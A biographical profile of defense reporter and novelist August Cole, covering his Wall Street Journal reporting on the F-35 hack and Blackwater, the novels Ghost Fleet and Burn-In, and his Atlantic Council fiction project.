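# August Cole: defense reporter, novelist and co-founder of Useful Fiction

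## What did August Cole report on, and why did he leave journalism?

August Cole is an American writer of fiction about future war. He is a founder and managing partner of Useful Fiction, a firm that writes such stories for armed forces and companies, and a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. With the political scientist P. W. Singer he wrote two novels, *Ghost Fleet* (2015) and *Burn-In* (2020). Before that he worked as a journalist for about eleven years, first covering business and later the companies that arm and supply the US military.

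Useful Fiction is the name of the firm, while "useful fiction" in lowercase means a story based on documented research and written to inform decisions as well as to entertain. Cole and Singer also call the method FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence", in imitation of intelligence-service abbreviations such as HUMINT (human intelligence). *August Cole*, a profile at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), explains the term as "fiction+intelligence". A nonresident fellow is affiliated with a think tank or school and writes and speaks under its name without being on its full-time staff.

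### MarketWatch, 1998 to 2006

Cole traces his interest in strategy and conflict to growing up in Seattle during the Cold War. He told the defense podcast Building the Base, in an interview for the tenth anniversary of *Ghost Fleet*, that he had wanted to become a diplomat, perhaps even ambassador in Moscow, so he took Russian lessons on weekends. Much of the reading he remembers was cyberpunk, science fiction set in a gritty near future of advanced technology and computer networks. He liked that William Gibson's novels had both fax machines and something close to the internet. He also read Tom Clancy. Weinberger (2015), then national security editor of The Intercept, credits Clancy with inventing the techno-thriller, a suspense novel whose plot depends on realistic detail about weapons and technology. Cole names Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*, which follows a third world war from five or six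 points of view, as an inspiration for *Ghost Fleet*.

Cole earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Pennsylvania in 1997 and the next year joined MarketWatch, a financial news website, where he was an editor and reporter until 2006. According to *August Cole*, the author biography on the *Burn-In* website, he wrote about cars, airlines and the internet economy, and started covering defense there. The references in Wikipedia's *August Cole*, a draft entry awaiting review, include company news he wrote for MarketWatch, such as stories on a rise in America West's shares (June 2005) and on the weapons maker General Dynamics beating forecasts (April 2006).

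In 1999 Cole traveled from San Francisco to Seattle to cover the street protests against the World Trade Organization. About 25 years later, on Building the Base, he connected that episode with China's economic rise and with his own attempts to understand where the country was going. By then he was already known for a novel about a war with China, so the connection is weak evidence of what he thought in 1999.

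Cole was writing about private military contractors by August 2005, when he asked who would protect the reconstruction of Iraq if the United States began to bring home its 138,000 troops (Cole, 2005). Many engineers and aid officials worked outside the military's protection and hired their own guards. Cole reported an official estimate of more than $2 billion for project security, nearly twice the earlier figures, but the inspector general for the reconstruction thought even this was too low. The head of an industry association told him that 6,000 to 8,000 foreigners and 14,000 to 20,000 Iraqis were doing security work in the country. A troop withdrawal might bring security firms more business, but it might also lead builders to decide that Iraq was too dangerous and leave, in which case, the association's head said, "a big chunk of the market goes with them." Cole also gave an unofficial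 count of 255 contractors killed.

Between his two reporting jobs, Cole studied in the mid-career program at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and received a master's degree in public administration in 2007. He joined The Wall Street Journal in Washington that year.

### The Journal and the F-35

A defense-industry reporter covers companies whose main customer is the government. Like any business reporter, they write about earnings, contracts, mergers and new products. But a decision at the Pentagon or in Congress can determine whether a product succeeds or is canceled, so they also have to follow budgets, strategy and weapons programs, and need sources among officials as well as executives. Cole covered both business and policy at the Journal, writing about the makers of military drones in August 2009 and, with his colleague Yochi Dreazen, about a Pentagon strategy review in January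 2010. According to his biography on the *Burn-In* site, he also covered sales of F-16 fighters to Iraq and large defense contractors' development work in Africa under the label "smart power".

Cole's best-known story, written with Gorman and Dreazen, appeared on April 21, 2009. Military Aerospace's *Hacking into the Joint Strike Fighter program* (2009) describes it as that day's lead story in the Journal. It reported that spies had broken into the computers of the Joint Strike Fighter program, which was developing the F-35 at a cost of about $300 billion, more than the Pentagon had ever spent on a weapon. Six current and former officials confirmed repeated break-ins, which went back at least to 2007. The intruders got in through the networks of two or three contractors, reached the system that diagnoses maintenance problems during flight, and copied several terabytes of data on the plane's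 design and electronics. Such data could make the aircraft easier to defend against.

The three reporters wrote that the most sensitive material was on computers with no internet connection, and that the spies had not reached it. Investigators could not tell exactly what was stolen because the intruders had encrypted the data as they took it. Former officials thought the attacks came from China, and one person briefed on the matter said they had been traced with a "high level of certainty" to known Chinese internet addresses, but Gorman and colleagues warned that attackers can easily hide their location. The Chinese Embassy called the allegations of cyber espionage "intentionally fabricated".

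Before publication, the Pentagon would not discuss the F-35 directly; a spokesman said only that its systems "are probed daily". Lockheed Martin, the lead contractor, declined to comment. Within hours of publication, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did hackers break into a top-secret USAF program?*, the Pentagon spokesman Bryan Whitman told reporters that he was "not aware of any specific concerns." The department then refused to discuss any infiltration, "alleged or actual". Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program* reports that, after the story ran, Lockheed said it believed the Journal "was incorrect in its representation of successful cyber attacks", and that its chief financial officer knew of no breach of classified information.

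The second reply does not conflict with the article because, as Defense Industry Daily pointed out, thieves can take a great deal of useful material without touching anything classified. The first reply does contradict the article, so the dispute is between a contractor with a program to protect and six officials whom the Journal did not name.

The worry was not new. In May 2008 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, had obtained a report by the Pentagon's inspector general suggesting that F-35 technology might have leaked through BAE Systems, one of the main contractors. The inspector general withdrew the report that October for lack of sufficient evidence. On the day of the Journal story, POGO announced that the newspaper had confirmed its concerns. That overstated the story a little, because the Journal did not say which contractors' networks the spies had entered.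 The newspaper added statements from officials that thefts had taken place, and some idea of their size.

The F-35 hacking story carried the bylines of Siobhan Gorman, August Cole and Yochi Dreazen, in that non-alphabetical order, and Evan Perez contributed. Gorman was the Journal's intelligence correspondent. In an archived segment of the public-radio program The World (2013), the host introduces her as "the reporter responsible for breaking this story". Cole's biographies use the words "helped break", which fits the shared credit. On the anniversary podcast, he spoke more loosely of "breaking the story about hacking the F-35" while listing big stories he had been lucky enough to cover.

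### Blackwater in Kabul

Blackwater, a North Carolina security company, became notorious in September 2007, when its guards killed 17 Iraqis in Baghdad. Cole covered its business and its legal troubles. In early December 2008 he reported on its plan to sell protection against pirates, and within a week he and Perez wrote about manslaughter charges against its guards. By the spring of 2009 the company had renamed itself Xe.

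On May 5, 2009, four men working for Paravant, a Blackwater subsidiary, were involved in a shooting in Kabul. Scahill (2009), in *Obama's War*, quotes Cole's report on it at length. Cole wrote, citing a person familiar with the incident, that at least some of the men had allegedly been drinking that evening. He added that off-duty contractors were not supposed to drink or carry weapons. The Journal also reported that the men were there because Paravant was a subcontractor of Raytheon, the defense manufacturer, on an Army training program worth more than $11 billion over ten years. Scahill, an independent journalist who had followed Blackwater closely, thought this was the bigger news because Paravant had not drawn public attention before. Scahill names only Cole, but Cole may have shared the byline.

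The company's spokeswoman, Anne Tyrrell, told the Journal that Paravant had ended the men's contracts "for failure to comply with the terms of their contract" and was cooperating with the authorities. The US military initially said that the contractors had stopped for a traffic accident and that a vehicle had approached in a way they felt was threatening. Scahill published, without vouching for it, an account from a law firm speaking for the four men, which said an "insurgent vehicle" had turned around and tried to run them down. The lawyers also claimed that Blackwater had armed the men against the terms of its own authorization and was holding them in Kabul against their will.

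Later proceedings bore out much of what Cole had reported. In January 2010 the Justice Department (2010) announced a 13-count indictment of two of the men, Justin Cannon and Christopher Drotleff, on charges that included second-degree murder. A month later, Carl Levin chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing *Contracting in a Counterinsurgency* (2010) and read out the finding of the American general in charge of training Afghan forces. The general had said that the contractors appeared to have broken the rules on alcohol, the use of force and movement, and to have had no authority to carry weapons. A former Paravant vice president had told the committee that the company created the Paravant name to escape the "baggage" of the Blackwater name. Levin also said that when Raytheon accused Paravant of failing to control its staff, Paravant replied that it would have to ask for more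 money if Raytheon wanted supervision at all hours.

The Justice Department (2011) said the evidence at the March 2011 trial showed that Cannon and Drotleff had left their base without permission and fired into the back of a civilian car that was trying to pass the scene of the accident. A passenger and a man walking his dog died. The lawyers' story of a car bearing down on the men fits badly with shots from behind. The jury convicted both men of involuntary manslaughter over one death but acquitted them of murder, the weapons charges and the counts concerning the other two victims, Fox News reported in *Ex-Blackwater contractors guilty in Afghan's death*. Drotleff received 37 months in prison and Cannon two and a half years, according to JURIST's *Convicted ex-Blackwater contractor sentenced to 2.5 years in prison for manslaughter* (2011). By then Cole had been out of journalism for about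 a year.

### Leaving the Journal

Cole left journalism in 2010. He now says he wanted to write about "what was going to happen next". On Building the Base, he said that much of what was coming seemed beyond the grasp of conversations in Washington. He gave this account about fifteen years later, when it was also an argument for his firm, which offers to help clients imagine what their own discussions leave out.

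In his earlier accounts, the first of them from 2015, Cole put more emphasis on his wish to write fiction. That year he told the news site Morning Consult, in an interview that the Atlantic Council excerpted, that he had always wanted to write a novel. He decided to try while on a trip to Liberia for the Journal, influenced by Stephen King's *On Writing* and the spy thrillers of Alex Berenson, a former newspaper reporter. He then quit, and wrote between five and seven each morning. In another interview that year, also on the Atlantic Council's site, he spoke of a "lifelong dream" of giving readers the experience he had once had with *Red Storm Rising*.

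Two years later, Cole gave another reason in *War Books*, a series run by the Modern War Institute at West Point. He wrote that he had quit "to give fiction a shot", in part because, while reporting on private military companies, he kept telling himself that nobody could make this stuff up.

Cole could easily have had all of these reasons. His worry about the future also appears early. The Morning Consult article already describes him, just out of the Journal, as well aware that American weapons were vulnerable to threats the country was not taking seriously, which is very close to the F-35 story. Still, the older accounts mainly describe a reporter who wanted to be a novelist, and the complaint about Washington's conversations becomes prominent only later. I'm inclined to put more trust in the simpler explanation, that he wanted to write novels.

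Cole left journalism before work began on *Ghost Fleet*, which Singer and Cole (2025) date to 2012 in *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*. He had met Singer through his reporting. Small Wars Journal's *August Cole*, an early biography, describes him as an adjunct fellow at the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, still working on the defense industry.

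## How did Cole and P. W. Singer write Ghost Fleet and Burn-In, and what came of them?

Before *Ghost Fleet*, P. W. Singer wrote nonfiction, including *Corporate Warriors*, on private military companies, and *Wired for War*, on military robots. By 2015 he was a strategist at New America, a Washington think tank. He had met Cole while working as a policy analyst on the subjects that Cole covered as a reporter. Singer recalled in an interview collected in Vanguard's *Q & A about Ghost Fleet* that they became friends and discovered that both had spent childhood vacations reading Tom Clancy and William Gibson.

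### Two nonfiction writers choose a novel

The conversations about China that led to *Ghost Fleet* began in 2011 or 2012. Pentagon planners were then preparing mainly for terrorists and insurgents, while many in Washington expected to draw China into the American-led order as a partner. Cole and Singer doubted that China's rise would stay peaceful, which they attributed to their reading of history, Chinese military doctrine and Communist Party messaging, "as well as our gut instincts". Official language had barely changed when the book came out. Jacobsen, an Air Force colonel at the service's Air University, notes in the review *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* that the 2015 National Security Strategy still welcomed a "stable, peaceful, and prosperous China."

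Cole said on Building the Base that a nonfiction book would have been easier for both him and Singer, but neither thought it was the right way to make the case. Singer said in 2015 that a novelist can set a story in the future and play out a "what if", and that a staff officer can more easily hand the boss a thriller for a long flight than a volume of policy papers.

Cole and Singer took the form of *Ghost Fleet* from Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*, which uses many viewpoints to cover oil fields and economics as well as the fighting. They wanted the same breadth for a war that would also reach space and computer networks. Singer told Schneider in *The best books on World War III* that the biggest failure of realism in Clancy's novel was that all the weapons work as planned, so he and Cole made the technology in *Ghost Fleet* fragile.

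*Ghost Fleet* takes its title from the nickname of a real reserve of old ships, some of which the government keeps in Suisun Bay near San Francisco. Cole and Singer write in *Traveling Back to Look Ahead at the Future of War* that the ships raised the uncomfortable question of whether a future war could go so badly that the United States would need them back.

### From trade press to plot

Cole says he and Singer began with nonfiction research, using only open sources. They read Chinese doctrine, patents and scholarship, as well as trade-press articles on topics as narrow as China's progress with helicopter transmissions. They also reviewed contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, visited consumer trade shows, and drew on Pentagon war games they had helped organize. They included a technology in the book only if it had reached at least the research or prototype stage.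 Defense One's *What Fiction Can Tell You About a Future War With China* (2015) describes the book in much the same way, with examples ranging from railguns to the manipulation of memories.

They also met people who might fight in such a war, including destroyer captains, fighter pilots, Chinese generals, venture capitalists and hackers from the Anonymous collective. Some of these meetings changed the story. Singer told Weinberger that people at US Cyber Command "weren't even thinking about" hacker groups joining a war on their own initiative, as one does in the novel. Pilots advised on what a future dogfight might look like and admitted they had mixed feelings about flying alongside drones.

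In Cole's account, characters and plot came next. With about seven main characters, he and Singer accepted that none would have much depth. Singer, however, told Schneider that "you have to start with the story," and that a piece of technology belongs in a scene only when a character reaches for it to solve a problem. The accounts are compatible if Cole meant the preparation and Singer the drafting, but the difference is relevant to a later complaint that the characters are there to showcase the gadgets. The two men traded drafts, each adding to and cutting from the other's work, a process both compare to 3-D printing.

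The book ends with nearly 400 endnotes, which fill about 30 pages. They let readers check that an outlandish device exists. When an interviewer asked about the book's figure that potential enemies make 78 percent of the microchips in the F-35, for instance, Singer could point to a DARPA presentation. Singer said that documenting everything also let him and Cole show they had revealed no secrets. Clancy had written about a stealth plane before the Air Force admitted having one, and Weinberger recalled allegations that Clancy had received classified leaks. Cole also hoped readers would see how much information was freely available and start putting it together for themselves.

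The notes can show that a technology exists, but not that it would perform in battle as it does in the scene.

### The railgun

While Cole and Singer were doing their research, the Navy was developing a railgun, which fires a projectile by electromagnetic force instead of gunpowder. Cole recalls that the military took the weapon very seriously despite "massive engineering challenges", and that the obvious question for anyone paying for it was how likely it was to work.

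In *Ghost Fleet*, the railgun is mounted on the USS *Zumwalt*, a real stealth destroyer that was under construction in Maine when the novel appeared. One storyline follows the ship's refit. An admiral who inspects the ship predicts that a working railgun will be "a game-changer for the fleet", and at the climax the gun bombards Chinese positions ashore and turns a key battle. Cole told Building the Base that he and Singer gave a mothballed program a front-line role partly to send the message that "this stuff is hard and technology is not always the answer."

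The story is an odd way to send that message because, by Jacobsen's account, it ends with a railgun round hitting a decisive target. Whatever trouble the crew has had with the gun, it works when it matters. Singer also didn't treat the weapon as a cautionary tale when he spoke to senators a few months after publication. *The Lessons of World War 3*, his written statement (Singer, 2015), listed the railgun, with a range of 100 miles, among "potentially game-changing weapons" that lay just ahead.

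The Navy has since retired its railgun program. Singer and Cole say it did so "too early" and count the decision among their "Ghost Fleet moments", their phrase for events that bear out the novel. But the decision fits Cole's question about the odds at least as well as it fits that complaint.

### A war that starts in orbit

In *Ghost Fleet*, China is no longer communist. After a global economic crash, workers riot across the country and the army turns on the party's leaders instead of the crowds, according to Publishers Weekly. A council of officers and tycoons called the Directorate takes over. The Directorate, allied with Russia and rich in newly discovered energy, attacks the United States without warning.

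The war begins in space and on computer networks. China disables American satellites, and malware hidden in microchips cripples ships and aircraft. Hackers break into the Defense Intelligence Agency through a gardener's cellphone. The Chinese have also learned to find American nuclear submarines at sea. They sink much of the Pacific Fleet and occupy Hawaii.

The Americans recover by combining old and new methods. Marines in Hawaii become insurgents, and Singer said he and Cole drew on what US troops had learned from their enemies in recent wars. The Navy brings back old ships that aren't full of compromised electronics, while companies print spare parts and a billionaire joins the fight. A Russian general passes on a vital clue hidden in a remark about *Star Trek*. The *Zumwalt* then leads a task force back to Hawaii to clear the way for a landing.

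Reviewers of *Ghost Fleet* tended to like its technology more than its characters. Stratford (2016), in *Review Ghost Fleet*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, called the book a first-rate techno-thriller but found the characters clichéd and blamed Cole and Singer's inexperience with fiction. A reviewer for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, an Air University journal, called the book a "must read" for people interested in future conflict.

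### What the authors say the book did

According to New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military*, Cole and Singer have publicly credited the novel with three government investigations into military vulnerabilities, changes in training programs, testimony before Congress, and the name of a $3.6 billion unmanned-ship program.

*The Future of Warfare*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's record of its hearing on November 3, 2015, confirms that Singer testified. He was one of four witnesses, along with a former director of the National Security Agency, and he opened his statement by promising "a few of the lessons from my new book". Cole was not a witness. Singer was already an established defense analyst who had written several books, so the committee might well have invited him without the new one.

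Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office wanted money in fiscal 2018 for a new project also called "Ghost Fleet," a prototype force of unmanned vessels. The U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit to the Pacific* (2021) reports that by June 2021 one of them had traveled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast through the Panama Canal to the West Coast. Fabey (2022) reported that the office handed the program to the Navy in March 2022. C4ISRNET's *A classified Pentagon maritime drone program is about to get its moment in the sun* describes a larger purchase that grew out of the program, with $400 million requested for two large unmanned ships in 2020 and ten ships planned over five years. At that price, ten would cost about $2 billion.

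These reports establish that the program existed, but not where its name came from. "Ghost fleet" was already the nickname of the mothballed ships, as Cole and Singer explained when the book appeared, and an official naming a program for crewless vessels could have thought of it without reading the novel. Someone in the office may still have had the book in mind, since it was popular in those circles. The only evidence for that, and for the $3.6 billion figure, is Cole and Singer's word.

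The investigations are harder to check. Singer told O'Donnell, an Air Force veteran who edits the website In Military, that a Navy admiral had read one of the novel's nightmare scenarios, wondered whether it could happen, and learned from the note that it could. Singer said this "drove a DoD investigation" into supply-chain security, but he didn't name the admiral or the investigation. The evidence for the other two investigations also comes from the authors.

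Cole's own account of the supply-chain story is more modest, and easier to believe. On Building the Base, he said that staff in the Office of the Secretary of Defense were already worried about where the military's parts came from but had trouble making others care. They could hand colleagues the novel and tell them to "read this book and you'll understand why our hair is on fire." By this account, the novel helped staff explain a dull and difficult risk that they already knew about. Cole and Singer could hardly have discovered the problem themselves, because they had taken their figure on F-35 chips from a Pentagon agency.

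The claim that the novel changed training is the weakest. The authors offer no outside evidence that it changed any particular course, and some changes of the kind it might have encouraged came before it. In an interview from around the time of publication, Singer said that the Naval Academy had started a cybersecurity major that year and was teaching all its students to navigate by the stars in case satellites failed.

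There is better evidence that senior people read the book. Nissenbaum (2015) followed Singer around the Pentagon just before publication for *Author Warns U.S. Military to Focus on China*, an article in The Wall Street Journal. An aide to Navy Secretary Ray Mabus had made sure that Mabus read the novel, and the colonel who hosted a briefing for a dozen Air Force officers said it had helped start a debate. Cole used to work for the Journal, but these accounts come from named officials. Jacobsen, a critic of the novel, agrees that it had an "outsized impact in the defense world" and that many commanders asked their subordinates to read it. He thinks its greatest contribution may have been to popularize the idea that a war with China was possible and needed preparation. Russia's moves in Ukraine and China's in the South China Sea were pushing the Pentagon the same way in 2015, so nobody can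 say how much of that shift the book caused.

### Gadgets, budgets and strategy

Critics have accused Cole and Singer of being in love with technology. Cole's reply to one of them is "I don't think you finished the thing." Singer and Cole wrote that an American military professor, whom they did not name, had called them techno-optimists, when their point was that misplaced faith in machines leads to disaster if commanders ignore the human experience of war.

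Much of the plot supports the authors. The most advanced American weapons fail first, and a murderer in a city full of drones and DNA scanners escapes detection by low-tech means. But Jacobsen had clearly read to the end. He grants that the authors portray war as a contest of human wills, but calls the novel "fundamentally a book about gadgets on the battlefield", in which most characters serve to introduce a concept or a weapon. The authors' defense fits the opening disaster well but the victory less well, because the Americans win through determination with the help of a better gun.

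According to Singer and Cole, a Chinese officer who reviewed Ghost Fleet for one of his country's military colleges wrote that they were trying to justify an American buildup in order to start a war with China. They reply that the novel would be a poor advertisement for such a war, because the one it depicts neither starts nor ends well for the United States. In 2015, an interviewer for The American Conservative asked Singer whether the book would help the Navy and the defense industry argue for bigger budgets. "No, they don't need my help in that," he said. He complained that the Pentagon bought the wrong things, overpriced weapons that were meant to suit every kind of war and would be bad at all of them.

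Singer's Senate testimony partly supports this. He told the committee that "just spending more" was neither sustainable nor the right answer, and said plainly that he did not think war was inevitable. But he also urged senators to support a new generation of weapons and to plan for a conflict between great powers. There is little evidence for the officer's charge about motive, but he was right that the book was part of an American effort to prepare for war with China. Cole and Singer would say that such preparation prevents war.

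The objections to the book's strategy are more serious. In a piece also titled *Ghost Fleet*, Farley (2015) complains that Cole and Singer hurry past the reasons for the war as if they were incidental. States' reasons for fighting affect what they try to capture, how far they escalate and how much they will endure, so a scenario without convincing reasons is a poor guide to any of these. Eric Murphy, an Air Force strategist, was harsher in The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Ghost Fleet* (2015), calling the novel a "wild misrepresentation of risk".

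Jacobsen argues that by inventing the Directorate, Cole and Singer excused themselves from thinking about what the Chinese Communist Party wants and fears. He finds an invasion of Hawaii outlandish and the danger of nuclear escalation, which would overshadow any real war between the two countries, almost absent. Cole had told Weinberger that they replaced the party deliberately, to reverse a common assumption. On nuclear weapons, Singer joked that a realistic exchange would make a much shorter book, then added that cyberattacks might complicate each side's nuclear options. These are good reasons for a novelist, but weaker ones for a writer who takes the same scenario to the Pentagon as a warning. The endnotes document only the devices, so they don't support the politics.

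Jacobsen's doubts extend to the whole genre. He compares *Ghost Fleet* with two later novels of war between the United States and China, *2034* by James Stavridis and Elliot Ackerman and *White Sun War* by Mick Ryan. Such books, he writes, can stretch the imagination and give officers a simulated experience in which to practice their judgment. Their authors deny making predictions but often hope to influence policy, and readers can accept a theory of war in a story that they would have challenged in an essay. He therefore wants readers to examine the ideas in a novel as strictly as those in nonfiction. In all three books he finds cyber weapons that work like magic and a contrived ending. He thinks none of the authors found a believable way for such a war to stop, and he suspects that no believable way exists.

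### Burn-In

*Burn-In*, Cole and Singer's second novel, was published in 2020. It is set in a future Washington, at a time when millions of Americans are angry and afraid that automation has left them behind. Lara Keegan, a Marine veteran turned FBI agent, narrowly stops a bombing at Union Station and then receives orders to field-test a police robot called TAMS. A series of catastrophes follows, and she and the robot hunt a conspirator who is using new technology to tear the country apart.

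Cole and Singer wrote *Burn-In* by the same method as *Ghost Fleet*, which they now called the "no vaporware" rule. Singer told O'Donnell that it admits only technology already in use or at least in prototype, and the book again has notes for the reader to check. This time they researched automation instead of weapons. Singer thinks robotics and AI are closer to another industrial revolution, with software taking over decisions that people used to make, than to the robot rebellion that films have prepared people for. He and Cole wanted to explore what a machine may do on its own, who profits from the data it collects, and whom to hold responsible when it goes wrong. TAMS lets them raise these questions in a police investigation, where the convenience of a machine that sees everything conflicts with people's privacy.

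O'Donnell found *Burn-In* riveting and its future convincing, though he was introducing an interview with one of its authors. The novel seems to have had less influence on the armed forces than *Ghost Fleet*. P.W. Singer's *Full Site Text* (2026), a plain-text copy of his website, names seven American, British and Australian services and the CIA as having put *Ghost Fleet* on their reading lists, but names none for *Burn-In*. *Burn-In* is about policing and lost jobs, so its appeal to military readers was less obvious than that of a novel about a naval war.

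*Burn-In* let Cole explore subjects that his defense reporting and *Ghost Fleet* had only touched on, including work, surveillance at home and life alongside machines that make decisions. On Building the Base, he said the core of the novel was agency, people's wish to feel that they still have some control when so much is decided for them through apps and menus.

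## What has Cole done at think tanks and military schools?

Cole's first post after journalism was an adjunct fellowship at the American Security Project. His Small Wars Journal biography, *August Cole*, mentions the fellowship and also lists him as a member of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London. The biography is undated, but he most likely held the fellowship between 2010 and the fall of 2014, by which time he was at the Atlantic Council.

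### The Art of Future Warfare project

The Atlantic Council launched its Art of Future Warfare project on November 19, 2014, according to Small Wars Journal's *Atlantic Council Announces New Art of Future Warfare Project* (2014). Cole directed it until 2017. The Council wanted writers, illustrators, film directors and other artists to have "a valued place in the defense establishment's planning" for future conflict. Cole argued at the launch that the people responsible for national security could not adapt as fast as warfare and technology were changing, and needed outsiders to challenge their assumptions. Steven Grundman, a fellow at the Council, conceived and supervised the project, with money from the philanthropist George Lund.

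The work had started shortly before the official launch. That fall Cole moderated "The Future of Unknown Conflict", a discussion with Dave Anthony, a writer of the *Call of Duty* video games. *August Cole, Senior Fellow, Atlantic Council*, Federal News Network's introduction to a radio interview with him from the same weeks, compares the games to the simulation tools the Pentagon uses for training. This similarity helps explain why a think tank would invite a writer of the games.

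The project looked for new authors through contests. The first, "The Next Great War", asked for 1,500 to 2,500 words in the style of a front-page news story on the outbreak of a great-power war, a form Cole knew from his work as a reporter. USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *We'll Need Science Fiction To Imagine The Mind-Boggling Future Of War* mentions entries about a cyberwar that begins with a hacked pacemaker, an American major awaiting trial for treason during a Pacific war, and a Russian attack on a blacked-out Estonia. At least one serving officer entered; Cavanaugh (2015) reported in *Art of Future Warfare* that his 2,000 words "naturally, didn't win".

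Cole (2015) wrote in *Our Great War Synthesis* that one of the project's main missions was to create "Remember when?" moments about events that had not happened yet. Presumably a reader who already has a kind of memory of how a war began will be quicker to notice a real one starting.

For a later contest, Cole passed on advice from the novelist David Brin, one of the judges, to "Think PEOPLE!" Another contest, "After the War", asked for stories of 2,000 to 4,000 words about the aftermath of a future conflict, with entries due by November 2, 2015, according to Gizmodo's *'After The War' Story Contest Seeks To Imagine Post-War Futures*. A week after that deadline, the Atlantic Council appointed Max Brooks, who wrote the zombie novel *World War Z*, as a nonresident senior fellow for the project.

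Cole said on Building the Base that one of his favorite events brought graphic novelists to the Council to talk about urban warfare, including the value of data in that kind of fighting. The artists sold their books there, and the Council hung posters of graphic novels in its lobby, which he thought showed staff and visitors that trying something different was welcome.

The project also publicized Cole's own novel. The Atlantic Council's *Art of Future Warfare* listing has ten consecutive items featuring Cole from July 8 to August 4, 2015, and seven mention *Ghost Fleet*, including a panel called "How to Write and Fight World War III". By 2016 reporters were asking him for comment. The listing for that year includes his comments on Russia's hacking of the Democratic National Committee on the radio program *Marketplace* and on technology in American warfare in Politico.

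### War Stories from the Future

The project's first year ended with *War Stories from the Future*, an anthology that Cole edited and the Council published in November 2015. In the acknowledgments, Cole (2015) calls it the Council's first fiction collection and contrasts it with a growing belief that statistics and models are the best way to understand war.

The Atlantic Council's *War Stories from the Future* (2015) has ten stories, along with posters and other artwork. The project commissioned stories from established writers and added the contest winners. Ken Liu wrote about privateers in a cyberwar. Madeline Ashby wrote about street vendors, the least connected people in a highly connected Korean city, when war breaks out. In Jamie Metzl's story, an isolated drone commander has a therapy session with a machine. Ashley Henley, a contest winner, wrote the speech a president gives after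 a catastrophic cyberattack.

General Martin Dempsey, who had just retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote the introduction. He valued science fiction as a "mental laboratory" for trying out problems, but didn't think it was much use for prediction. He suggested that a writer who gets the future right was either too cautious or lucky. He told readers to argue with the authors' conclusions and refute them if they could.

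Cole's own contribution, "ANTFARM", takes place over Yemen about twenty years after Russia's first conflict with Ukraine. An international agreement has banned AI from defense since 2028, so the American military relies on a crowd of tens of thousands of civilians, code-named CLOUD NINE, who study images of possible targets from home or on the train to work. Nobody may fire without their approval, under new rules meant to reduce civilian deaths. Captain Aaron Fung spends a week at a time alone in a windowless converted airliner full of 3-D printers that make drones to order.

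The first strike goes roughly as planned. Two Marines have found a compound with eight people asleep inside, and 8,453 members of the crowd rate the target at 89.2 percent. Fung's plane drops a hundred small drones with blades, which kill the sentry and then attack the sleepers. Fung could watch up close but looks at the moonlight on the water instead.

Later an armed convoy chases the Marines as they leave. The Marines see attackers, but the crowd sees a tribal wedding that one member has waited all year to watch online, and its rating falls below 8 percent. Fung may overrule the crowd only if his systems fail or an enemy gets into the network. He tries to convince himself that one of these has happened, because military lawyers will examine his brain scans afterward. Then he shuts the crowd out and fires. Minutes later CLOUD NINE orders its own strike, on Fung, with a rating of 100 percent,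 which he has never seen before. The story ends as the blades cut through the fuselage.

Both sides in the story are right about the convoy, which is a wedding party and is also attacking the Marines. The crowd knows the families and the pilot knows the danger, so letting either one make the final decision will sometimes get the wrong people killed. Cole could have said that in one sentence of an essay, but the story makes the reader go through Fung's excuses with him. The ending is weaker as a warning, because Cole never explains how civilian reviewers gained the power to order a strike on an American officer. "ANTFARM" also has no endnotes, and its machines go well beyond the prototypes that Cole and Singer limited themselves to in their novels.

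Grundman connected the anthology to Pentagon policy in an essay for the Atlantic Council. Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was promoting "human-machine collaboration" as the core of a plan to stay ahead of rival powers. Grundman thought the stories showed how awkward that partnership could be. Remote weapons protect soldiers physically, he wrote, but also isolate them. He supervised the project, so his reading is sympathetic, though it fits Fung well enough.

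Cole continued to write for the Council after he stopped directing the project. "Omega", a story he wrote with Amir Husain, appeared in March 2019. It is about a war between Russia and NATO and opens with Polish special forces under fire north of Kyiv.

### West Point, Quantico and the Army

By August 2016 Cole was also a nonresident fellow at the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, the Army's academy for future officers. Cole published two short stories there. The first, on August 10, 2016, is about how useful technology is on the battlefield. The second, on January 11, 2017, imagines a war in Europe after NATO has amended Article V, the clause of its treaty under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

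Officers usually plan for Europe on the assumption that the allies will keep this promise. The second story has a political premise rather than a technological one. It replaces the current promise with a different one, so that officers have to consider how they would fight under it.

Cole is no longer a fellow of the institute, according to his Atlantic Council biography. The Modern War Institute invited him back on April 9, 2025, to discuss how working out a narrative can help people form a strategy.

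Cole held another nonresident fellowship at the Krulak Center, which promotes innovation and creativity at Marine Corps University in Quantico, Virginia. He probably held it in 2020 or later, since biographies that mention *Burn-In* list it, but his 2026 biographies don't. None of these biographies describes his duties. RUSI's *Fiction and Future Wars*, the page for a podcast on the value of science fiction to military leaders, lists him as a Krulak fellow.

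"Mad Scientist" is a designation, not a job, from a US Army program that collects ideas about future warfare from people inside and outside the service. Cole has written for the program's blog, and in June 2021 he and Singer recorded a podcast for it on how fictional intelligence differs from science fiction, according to the Atlantic Council's *Cole speaks with Mad Scientist Laboratory on the power of fictional intelligence* (2021).

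Much of his other contact with military schools has been through talks. When he visited Fort Benning, in Georgia, to speak about *Ghost Fleet*, he joined the soldiers for exercise at about five in the morning. He thought the Army could set aside time for writing with the same discipline. He told Building the Base that he was glad he never published the idea, because it would have sounded naive.

### Companies, Oslo and London

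Cole also worked for companies while he held these affiliations. According to an older biography at the Modern War Institute, he was writer-in-residence at Avascent, a consulting firm for industries that depend on government, while he directed the Art of Future Warfare project. He later became a senior advisor at the firm. *August Cole*, a New America profile from after 2017, lists that role and work on "creative futures" at SparkCognition, an AI company. The PRIO profile describes the SparkCognition work as consulting.

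His biographies don't show which posts paid him. Consulting normally pays, while nonresident fellowships often don't. Neither company appears in his 2026 biographies.

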